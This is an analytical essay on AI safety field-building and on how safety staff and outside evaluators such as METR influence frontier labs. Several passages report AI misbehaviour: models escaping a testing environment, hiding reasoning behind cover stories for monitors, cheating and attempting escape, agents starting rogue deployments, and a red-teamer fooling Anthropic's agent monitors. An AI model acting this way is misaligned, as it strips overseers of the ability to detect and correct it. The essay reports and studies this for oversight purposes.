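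All of these calculations treat capabilities researchers as interchangeable, but a few people speed up AI enormously, and they could reverse the result. If 999 out of 1,000 capabilities hires do negligible harm and the last one starts a company that undoes the good of 10,000 safety hires, the average capabilities hire undoes the good of ten safety hires, which is above the break-even figure of eight. Critics of field-building think something like this has already happened.

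### Did field-building create the labs?

In a comment on Bergal's post, one reader argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic resulted, loosely speaking, from efforts to get people working on catastrophic risks. Some of the founders took up AI partly because they believed it could be extremely dangerous, and some early backers shared that belief. The reader wasn't sure whether the companies should count as results of capacity-building, but wrote that if they do, it has "probably been strongly net negative to date".

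MATS and BlueDot can't have caused the founding of DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 or Anthropic in early 2021, all of which came before the first MATS programme. The objection concerns the wider movement that produced MATS and BlueDot, and the possibility that people who learn to take powerful AI seriously will decide to build it themselves.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it plausible but not obvious that the movement has done net harm. He argued that anyone who blames it for the labs must count its benefits just as broadly. Its members have long warned about AI in public, evidently out of altruism, and people deciding what to do about AI now turn to them. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up development.

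Bergal gave a similar reply. She guesses that the world would be worse off without the movement. She doubts that slower development would have given people much time for useful preparation, because they would have faced the same risks "more blindly". Extra years help only if people use them to prepare, and the people most likely to do so came from the movement that is blamed for speeding up AI development.

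This defence treats the movement's good and bad effects as inseparable, but a world with the warnings and without one of the labs might have been better than a world with both or neither. Nobody in the exchange estimated by how many months or years the labs' founding had sped up AI development, or what people would have done with the extra time, so Bergal's judgement and her critics' are both largely intuition.

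Bergal's other argument, which is more useful to a funder, is that AI now attracts so much money and interest from people with no special concern about catastrophe that new programmes can do little to speed it up. In 2010 a handful of people who expected human-level AI could start one of the world's leading labs, but a MATS graduate who joins a pretraining team today is one more employee in a very large industry. She expects that, for most programmes, the benefit of adding to the safety workforce will far outweigh any boost to capabilities. The chance that an alumnus will found the next frontier lab is harder to dismiss, particularly if programmes follow Ryan Kidd's advice to encourage founders more.

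Bergal also accepts that field-building can misrepresent important ideas to the public, alienate people who might have been sympathetic, or give power to people who make the field worse. She says the movement's substantial failures include the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX and gave money to causes the movement supports. She still believes the good has greatly outweighed the bad, and suggests that sceptics judge each programme separately, since they may find some they like.

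Habryka distinguishes more sharply between programmes. He expects some capacity-building to be extremely good and some to be extremely bad, and thinks he can often predict which. His rough test is whether a programme mostly sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, rather than to positions that reward them mainly for helping others understand what is happening and for getting it right. LessWrong is meant to reward people in this second way, so the test favours his own kind of work.

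Habryka's test gives a different answer from MATS's ratio because it is based on the employer's incentives rather than the job. Nadia works on detecting deception, so MATS can count her among the eight. But her pay, shares and promotion prospects all depend on a company that earns its money from more powerful models. By Habryka's test, she would be at risk of working towards the company's goals, unless safety staff can change what the company does. If she had gone to METR to test the same models, her work would be similar, but her employer would gain much less from the models' success. A founder who sells a safety product to the labs falls between these two cases.

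The test could steer careful people away from the places where the most dangerous decisions are made, and it is hard for outsiders to apply. Habryka said his full view would not fit into a sentence, but he offered to register predictions about which classes of programme will turn out well or badly. MATS could help test those predictions by publishing where its alumni work after one, two and three years, what they do there, and how many have moved between safety and capabilities work since leaving the programme.

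## How safety staff are meant to change what a frontier lab does

The deception detector that Nadia develops on her lab's safety team protects nobody if it remains a research paper. Engineers must build it into the product, and managers must accept the drawbacks. Safety staff can try to influence these decisions by doing research, developing safeguards that are easy to adopt, sharing information or arguing their case, or they can leave and speak publicly.

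### Research that a lab adopts

In December 2025, Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast asked Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, which outside research had helped the company most. Shah named Redwood Research's work on AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm. Redwood distinguishes trusted models, which are too weak to carry out serious sabotage, from untrusted ones, which might be capable of it. A lab could have a trusted model read everything an untrusted one writes and alert a person to anything suspicious. Redwood's first paper on control showed how to compare such arrangements by safety and usefulness.

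Shah said that DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but that Redwood's framework had influenced how he thought about doing it. He expects DeepMind to rely on control in the medium term when it argues that its Gemini models are safe to use inside the company.

The researchers in this case worked for a nonprofit, so a MATS fellow who joins Redwood may affect what a lab does without working at one. But DeepMind also needed someone on staff who understood the research and had the standing to use it.

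Research is easier to adopt if a lab can test it on the models it already has. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once hoped to reverse-engineer language models completely. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why the team now prefers problems where it can measure progress on current models. It draws on Anthropic's study of a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested. In that study, a simple technique called steering, which directly adjusts the model's internal activity, worked better than more complicated methods.

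Shah's team has more good ideas than it can put into practice. Over the past year or two, it has increasingly needed software engineers relative to researchers, because it needs people who will do the obvious thing and get it into the product. Most research fellowships aim to produce a paper. A fellow who has learned to choose an original question and write up the answer may be a better fit for the employers MATS interviewed than for Shah's team.

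### Safeguards cheap enough to ship

DeepMind has to produce a single set of model weights, the numbers that determine how Gemini behaves, and they must meet perhaps 100 requirements at once. These include following instructions, replying quickly, speaking many languages and refusing dangerous requests. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at something else, so Shah says the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they can't solve every problem.

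He advises outsiders to treat AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. He thinks the companies care about safety but everyone there is busy, so a researcher should explain exactly what to change and why it won't harm the company's other goals.

Suppose Nadia's lab produces 100 million replies a day, of which 1,000 are deceptive. Her first detector catches 900 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, or about a million a day. The lab can't review that many, and customers would leave if it blocked them all. Her second detector catches only 800 but wrongly flags just one honest reply in 10,000, or about 10,000 a day. The lab might ship the second one, but improving on the first takes months of engineering that may never lead to a paper.

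Nanda recommends looking for allies who want a safeguard for other reasons. According to *Neel Nanda on Leading a Google DeepMind Team at 26*, a summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours, he sees a large company as a collection of decision-makers who often overlook useful safety work. He also said, "If your safety work doesn't advance capabilities, it's probably bad safety work." He reasons that safety research tries to make models do what people want, and customers will pay for that. For example, a model that cheats to score well on its training tasks is both less safe and less useful. He would judge a project by whether it advances safety more than capabilities in general.

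This advice works best for safeguards that also improve the product. It offers little help to someone who wants the lab to delay a launch by six months, since the sales team gains nothing from the delay.

### Informing colleagues and leaders

Information changes a decision only if the people in charge don't already have it and would act differently if they did. Nanda suggests that safety teams back senior people who already favour caution and supply them with evidence. A junior researcher rarely has the authority to stop a launch, but can show a senior ally what the model does wrong.

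DeepMind runs some tests before every launch, including tests of whether a model will help someone write a suicide note or incite violence. Shah says the company won't launch a model if the results are bad enough. In this case, a safety team's findings lead to action because the company has already decided how to respond to them.

A lab's leaders are less likely to learn anything new from general warnings. Someone who joins Anthropic to convince its leaders that AI is dangerous will find that many of them already agree. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote in September 2026 that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

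### Arguing inside, and leaving

Safety staff can win an argument only if someone with authority agrees to give something up, and their employer can overrule them. A critic who signs as Remmelt points out in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, a post from about early 2024, that managers can order employees to do research they never signed up for and dismiss them if they refuse. Even a team that blocks a release may achieve less than it hoped, because the lab can keep using the model internally.

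Employees are harder to dismiss when they act together. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter that more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies signed after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a closed testing environment. The signatories asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so this was not simply staff opposing management. Because the request was to the government, the companies remained free to carry on in the meantime.

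Someone who resigns gives up most of their influence inside the company, so resigning is worthwhile only if they can achieve more outside it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A move like his transfers expertise from one lab to a competitor. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he says he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so many people to read the letter.

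### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, where he led a team that studied how AI might transform the world. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design Claude's "constitution", the document that sets out how Anthropic's model should behave and what character it should have. The job gave him an unusually direct route to influence, since Anthropic wanted his help with a document it already planned to use.

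Carlsmith takes seriously the argument that this work matters little because the greatest danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and a rule against taking over the world is much easier to write than to enforce. He replies that an obedient system could still cause a disaster if people had given it bad instructions. The document's contents could also affect how people misuse AI. He also expected to learn how a lab works, after years of writing about labs from a distance.

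He also answers six objections to safety-minded people working at labs, and grants something to each.

| Objection | What Carlsmith grants | His reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic does more harm than good | He is less sure than he would like to be that it does good | He thinks the world would be worse without it, and one person can do good work even in a harmful organisation |
| People should work to restrain AI development from outside the labs | Restraint is extremely important | Safety research matters too, and labs can support restraint by sharing evidence of danger |
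| Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent | This can cause groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company | He accepts the cost because the work he wants to do is best done there |
| Employees can't speak freely | Social pressure and confidentiality may limit him | He needs approval only for writing about his own work at Anthropic, and would leave if he couldn't write enough |
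| The job will distort his views | Colleagues, salary and shares could all do so | He published his views beforehand and plans to keep his finances secure enough to leave |
| Joining looks like an endorsement | He does trust Anthropic more than some competitors | He wrote the essay partly to show how limited his endorsement is |

The limits on what safety staff can change are considerable. Carlsmith thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He writes that in a wiser world, nobody would allow Anthropic or its competitors to try. He can imagine a time when Anthropic should leave the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would. He is wary of any case for joining that relies on the company making large commercial sacrifices.

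One reader thought the essay amounted to "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and wanted Carlsmith to campaign for an international treaty instead. Another replied that he weighed the arguments differently. Both views are hard to assess because Carlsmith chose not to explain what else he might have done. A talent organisation that advises its fellows needs to compare a job at a lab with the best job they could get elsewhere.

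### The case against joining

Remmelt believes safety staff at labs do harm on balance. He doubts they can find general ways to contain AI systems while other engineers keep making those systems more complex. He argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies sell them, and that research into dangerous abilities can inspire others to build them. He expects commercial pressure to divert the safety work from its purpose.

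Nanda and Remmelt agree that safety research often makes a better product. Nanda sees this as an advantage because a lab is then more likely to use the research, while Remmelt objects that a better product brings in money for the next, more powerful model. A fellow choosing between these views needs to know how much a given project speeds up the lab and how much it reduces the danger from each model, which neither Nanda nor Remmelt has measured.

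Remmelt also objected to 80,000 Hours listing jobs at labs, including some outside safety. The charity removed one listing he had flagged, but replied that working at a lab can be the best career step for some of its readers, even in a non-safety role. Shah, who leads a company safety team himself, told Wiblin that such teams are "probably the biggest force for what actually happens" on the technical side of AI safety.

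More recent criticism has focused on Anthropic. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Some signatories were safety researchers and others want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree on what Anthropic should do.

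Someone could sign that statement and still think safety researchers should work at Anthropic, just as someone who thinks a hospital is unsafe may want better doctors there. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks Anthropic suits people who believe its methods can solve the problem, but is far less promising for those who believe the problem requires more than those methods.

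### Legitimacy

One criticism in Remmelt's post is that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers, whatever the quality of the research. A reader added that 80,000 Hours may lend labs some of its reputation by recommending their jobs.

When Leike left OpenAI, Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had benefited most from AI specialists' concern about safety, and that engineers might avoid companies they considered reckless. A respected safety team could therefore help a lab recruit engineers, and if some of them work on capabilities, the team could indirectly speed up the lab. Nobody has estimated how many capabilities engineers one more safety researcher attracts.

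Safety staff can also damage a lab's reputation. Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. That admission was harder to dismiss because he worked there. If he had left years earlier, readers might have wondered whether he still knew what was happening at the lab.

### Pay and loyalty

Remmelt also thinks it is hard to keep your own judgment while working long hours with people paid by the same company. Owning shares in the company adds to the problem, because their value can fall if the company slows down. Carlsmith accepts that an employee with a say in safety decisions might be able to affect the value of their own shares.

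The public record doesn't suggest that pay stops lab staff from seeing the danger. Hubinger was an Anthropic employee when he gave his estimate. Pay could more easily affect what they do about it, since someone can honestly believe that AI might kill everyone and still conclude too quickly that their own lab should build it. People who become convinced that their lab shouldn't build it tend to leave, so the remaining staff look more united than a random sample of everyone who ever joined.

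A better test would compare the same people's beliefs before they joined a lab and several years later. Carlsmith published his views before joining, so this comparison is possible for him. A fellowship could ask participants to privately record their views before applying to a lab, such as what would make them leave.

### Would someone else fill the post?

A reader of Remmelt's post argued that if a safety-minded candidate turns down a job, the lab will hire someone less skilled and less concerned about safety. The lab would still gain most of the reputational benefit, but the work would be worse. The reader extended this to capabilities jobs, reasoning that they would otherwise go to equally skilled engineers who don't worry about safety. A safety-minded engineer in such a job might also hear about risky projects that the safety team doesn't, and colleagues might listen more closely because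 worrying about safety isn't the engineer's job.

Remmelt replied that people should think about this as a community. He argued that one person's refusal to work at a lab may change nothing, but if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending labs altogether, they would warn the public and make it easier to restrict the companies. He would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join" the labs.

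How much a person can affect a lab by joining or refusing depends on d, which measures how hard they are to replace. If d is high, a good safety researcher makes a difference inside a lab, but a boycott would also hurt the lab. If d is low, neither joining nor refusing does much. The argument for joining instead of boycotting therefore holds only if the replacements would be nearly as good at building models but much less committed to making them safe. This is plausible for a capabilities post but less so for a safety team, where hundreds of applicants may share the same concerns, though few may have the skills.

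### Anthropic drops its commitments to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors kept going. The organisers of the November statement cite this decision as one of their reasons.

Three months earlier, Carlsmith had seen the limits of such voluntary promises, especially as competition increases. Critics had complained that Anthropic was quietly loosening its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on the safeguards that more capable models require. After one change, the policy no longer required Anthropic to protect model weights from theft by employees with access to them. Carlsmith had not examined the changes in detail and thought they might have been reasonable, but they still added to his concern.

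Shah suggests that safety staff might want labs to make fewer commitments because views on what is safe can change. Two or three years before his interview, many people wanted labs to train models on more alignment research so that the models would get better at it. The prevailing view is now nearly the opposite, because such texts could teach a model how to play a malicious AI or evade safeguards. A lab that had promised to include these texts would have committed itself to a mistake.

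His example concerns a research method, which a lab should change when it learns more. But a promise to pause is supposed to hold when competition makes it hard to stop, which is also when a company can most easily find reasons to change its mind.

Anthropic's decision doesn't reveal what its safety staff advised. They may have opposed the change or agreed with it. The outcome also doesn't prove that they lack influence, since without them Anthropic might have made the change sooner or never made the promise. Sharma's resignation in the same month isn't evidence of a protest against the change. For a talent organisation, a promise to pause is a poor reason to choose one employer over another, because a lab's policies can change within months of a fellow's arrival.

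### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). The company's own *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists more changes and describes a broader pause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

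OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

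The pauses show that a leading lab will give up some days of frontier work after a serious incident. Safety staff hope to bring about such decisions, and the new rules create work that suits them, such as writing and checking safety cases. They probably helped bring the pauses about. But the company made the decision, and its actions don't show whether a safety researcher or an executive first called for the pauses, or the security team insisted on them. A lab with no safety team might also have stopped after the same incident, if only to find out what had gone wrong.

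Former fellows work at OpenAI, so some may have contributed. To claim part of the credit, a programme would need evidence of what a particular alumnus did, such as a test that revealed the problem or a halt procedure they designed. OpenAI could provide this evidence without revealing technical secrets by saying which teams found the problem and who recommended stopping.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

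Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining rather than safety. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he considered the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on the companies, but didn't call it fake. In his view, their researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

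He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

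Within five days the post had more than 160 million views on X, compared with about six million for Leike's and one million for Sharma's. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two more of Anthropic's safety researchers, joined Hubinger in supporting Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Unlike in the decisions on pausing, named safety staff are on record here. They helped make a pretraining researcher's warning credible while keeping their jobs.

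Lichtenberg cautions against treating the size of the audience as evidence that Coxon was right. People may believe something because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The timing also helped, since Americans had turned against new data centres earlier in the year. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026), whose fiancé works at Anthropic, observes that AI companies are flawed messengers about these risks because people can suspect them of marketing or of seeking favourable regulation. Coxon was harder to suspect of these motives because he had just given up his job and his Anthropic shares.

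Politicians responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development when Coxon resigned. Coxon had suggested that governments or companies might need to temporarily ban improvements in model capabilities, though he left the details open. Forlini (2026) nevertheless complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger.

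Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that they drew different conclusions. In an essay published four days after the resignation, Amodei argued for pacing AI development, but wrote that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. Later that month Coxon replied that if a race is inevitable, you shouldn't take part in it. According to *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (凤凰网, 2026), he accused Anthropic of largely starting the latest race, over self-improving AI, because it believed the race was coming anyway. Amodei answers that if Anthropic moves too slowly, the wrong people will end up controlling the technology.

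Coxon may not have prompted the essay or OpenAI's second pause, which began 12 days after his post. Anthropic co-founders had already signed the letter on pacing in July, and OpenAI had announced its first pause in August. OpenAI also gave a specific reason for the second pause, the model that reached the internet. Coxon may have made caution easier to defend inside both companies, but that would be hard to detect from outside. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that he also urged other staff to reconsider their work. If many resigned, that would be easier to measure than a change in what people say at meetings.

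Sceptics tried to link the episode to funding for safety-advocacy fellowships, but paddo considered those claims thin, and they don't establish that Coxon ever attended a talent programme. There is also no documented link between such a programme and the decisions at Anthropic in February or at OpenAI in August and September.

The careers call that led Nanda towards AI safety is much better documented. 80,000 Hours says he has mentored about 50 people, seven of whom do important work at frontier AI companies. To find out whether that work has changed anything, an evaluator could ask each of the seven to name one decision their lab made differently because of them, then ask the manager who made the decision to confirm it.

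## Whether frontier labs will stay open to outsiders

Neel Nanda's seven former mentees could do important work at frontier AI companies only because those companies hired them. Someone who starts a fellowship in 2027 may find it harder to get a similar job. Training safety researchers outside the labs makes most sense if labs keep hiring them, give outside researchers enough access to study their models, and act on what outsiders find.

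Any of these three channels can close while the others stay open. A lab could hire dozens of MATS graduates but refuse to let a nonprofit test its strongest model. It could also allow the testing, read the findings and change nothing. During 2025 and 2026 Anthropic took in many more newcomers through its own programmes, and a few evaluators were able to examine internal models much more closely. Most outside researchers did not get that access, and there is little public evidence that outside findings changed what a lab did.

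### Fellowships run by the labs

Anthropic's Fellows Program began in December 2024. At first it lasted six months and took 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. It now lasts four months, and Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic's researchers propose safety projects, fellows choose among them, and each fellow gets a mentor and about $15,000 of computing a month. More than 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship.

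Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic. At that rate, Anthropic would have hired about 70 of 200 fellows. Larkin cites an estimate that the programme accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, so many of the people Anthropic hired might have entered the field without it.

The Anthropic Residency, which took applications until 22 November 2026, is for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers, who don't need a background in machine learning. Placements last from six weeks to six months and pay the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic argues that as models improve, researchers increasingly need the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing, and that senior people from other fields often already have it. The employers MATS interviewed valued the same ability. Anthropic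 wants every resident to be ready for full-time AI research afterwards, "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere", but it is too early to know what share will go on to do it.

Anthropic has also widened the purpose of its fellowships. In January 2026 it described the Fellows Program as a way to "accelerate AI safety research". In a later listing from the University of Chicago, the aim is to foster "AI research and engineering talent". USC Viterbi, an engineering school, lists tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems alongside safety and security.

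Another fellowship recruits philosophers, economists, lawyers and other scholars for four months at $100,000 to $167,000. According to Anthropic's job advert, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, they design tests and training environments that push Claude on the hardest problems in their fields. This work could make Claude better at advising on safety policy, but it would also make Claude more capable. A talent organisation that counts every lab fellowship as a safety placement would therefore include some people who mainly improve the product.

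OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its Safety Fellowship, a pilot for outside researchers that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, receive a stipend and computing support, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or dataset. OpenAI (2026) has published no conversion rate, and the first cohort hasn't finished.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams, one working on superintelligence alignment and the other on readiness for artificial general intelligence. The timing doesn't prove that one led to the other, but a fellowship is a weaker route into a lab if the teams its graduates might have joined no longer exist.

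### Competition with independent programmes

The labs' programmes compete with independent ones for applicants. Anthropic pays $3,850 a week, more than twice what MATS will pay in summer 2027, although MATS also provides free housing. For experienced researchers, the highest salary in the MATS Residency is below the lowest rate in Anthropic's.

MATS pays its residents less than Anthropic does but gives them more freedom. It lets them pursue their own agenda for up to two years and encourages them to take calculated risks, while Anthropic's residents work on problems its researchers have outlined. Someone whose idea will take two years to test, or might embarrass a lab, has a good reason to accept the lower salary.

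The programmes also compete for mentors, though lab staff still supervise people in outside programmes. MATS still offers mentors from the major labs, and Nanda wrote guidance for applicants to a recent round. Larkin lists people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the advisers to its residency. In turn, Anthropic's fellowship has used outside mentors, and OpenAI's fellows can work at Constellation alongside fellows from other programmes.

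Lab staff may not have time to mentor for both MATS and their own employers' programmes. Suppose 30 of MATS's 100 mentors work at labs and supervise an average number of fellows. If they all switched to their employers' programmes, MATS would lose 36 of its 120 places. Those would probably include some of the places applicants want most, because a mentor inside a lab can recommend a fellow to colleagues who are hiring.

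Some fellows take part in both kinds of programme, but nobody has published how many of Anthropic's fellows had already done MATS, SPAR or something similar. That number would show whether independent programmes train most of the people Anthropic tries out for four months before hiring, or whether Anthropic finds most of its newcomers itself. Either way, the labs' programmes raise p0, the chance that an applicant would have reached safety work without MATS, because someone MATS turns down may now get in through Anthropic.

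Independent programmes are still needed alongside labs' own fellowships. Anthropic turns away more than 98% of its applicants, and many of them need more practice before they apply again. Labs also have little reason to train staff for government institutes or think tanks, though they sometimes do so incidentally. Anthropic says it has helped many fellows find full-time safety work at other organisations. But its fellowship is built around its own research priorities, so it is not well suited to teaching people how to audit Anthropic.

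Independent programmes are most at risk if they mainly bring qualified engineers to a lab's attention. A lab that has watched someone work for four months doesn't need MATS to vouch for them. BlueDot's introductory courses are safer because they reach people long before any lab would consider paying them.

### Models that stay inside

A newcomer who doesn't join a lab can study only the models that labs make available, and those may be falling further behind the ones that matter most. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release them. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies.

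Some of those employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If they do, outsiders might get the benefits through products for science, mathematics or business, without direct access to the models.

Neither company has announced such a policy. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that it had already delayed the pretraining of one model to improve security. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An internal model can still cheat on its tasks or try to escape, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice.

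Suppose Nadia had joined a nonprofit instead of a lab and built a detector for signs of deception in a model's written reasoning, and it worked when she tested it on the best public model. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Nadia's detector might fail on such a model, and she would have no way to find out.

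METR studied the labs' internal models in February and March 2026, and its findings were more encouraging. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Mills's sources were describing models eight or nine months later, so both accounts could be accurate for their time. Only someone with access to the newest models can check whether the earlier finding still holds.

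Outsiders often test a model before its release, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so keeping models internal would also remove one of the usual occasions for testing. To avoid depending on release dates, METR prefers to assess a whole company at regular intervals, including the models that only its staff can use.

### What outside evaluators can see

METR's access has grown quickly. In 2025 Anthropic gave it complete drafts of a report on the risk that Claude might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) draws on further private evidence that METR requested, some of it provided in conversation. At that stage METR was mainly checking Anthropic's own case. In November 2025 it set out a plan to assess AI companies periodically (METR, 2025).

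METR tried this out a few months later in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

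The companies had no right to approve the public report, although some had held that right under earlier arrangements. Each could still remove private details and, until it approved the use of its private information, withdraw without anyone outside knowing. METR chose to disclose removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main findings.

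METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions. A reader of the report concluded more harshly: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR's website also acknowledges that the companies supply it with access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models. A company can legally withdraw both.

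In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team access close to an employee's. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

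Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

A November report shows why redaction rules matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason.

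Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from that assessment. That covers much more than the categories it described in October, so the assessment is not a fair test of the newer terms. If the embedded team's own reports contain more of the underlying evidence, that would be a real gain in openness.

Few people have anything like this access, and participants in the labs' own fellowships often have much less.

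| Who | What they can use | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | The strongest internal models and their unedited reasoning | Companies could withdraw or redact |
| Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Fellows | Frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tools | They work on a set project for four months |
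| Anthropic Fellows | Mainly open models and public interfaces | Projects follow Anthropic's research priorities |
| OpenAI Safety Fellows | Credits for OpenAI's models | No access to internal systems |

Labs have therefore given a handful of evaluators deeper access without extending it to many more outsiders. A typical MATS fellow gains nothing directly from METR's laptops at Anthropic, though a fellow who joins METR might. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with other organisations. The number of jobs with inside access could grow a good deal even if the labs share nothing more with the public.

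### Whether outside findings change decisions

The best-documented case of research by a newcomer changing a lab's safeguards comes from Anthropic's fellowship. A fellow developed a system for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Given only a few examples of an attack, the system blocks the whole class it belongs to. Anthropic says this became a key part of its safeguards for models that pose a higher risk of misuse. But Anthropic chose the fellow and supplied the mentor, so the case is better evidence that labs listen to people they select than that they listen to outsiders in general.

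METR had a more independent role when it tested the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents for severe misbehaviour. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company playing a hostile model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and planning, so current models would find the same attack very hard. An Anthropic employee started the collaboration, so safety staff can help outsiders get access as well as do research themselves, a benefit that counting their papers would miss. Anthropic could show that the test led to changes by publishing a list of the weaknesses it fixed as a result.

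Outside reviewers have also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 account of the risks from automated research and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought had too few respondents and too coarse questions to provide much evidence about the overall risk. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied more private evidence, including an internal review of its account and details of the survey questions.

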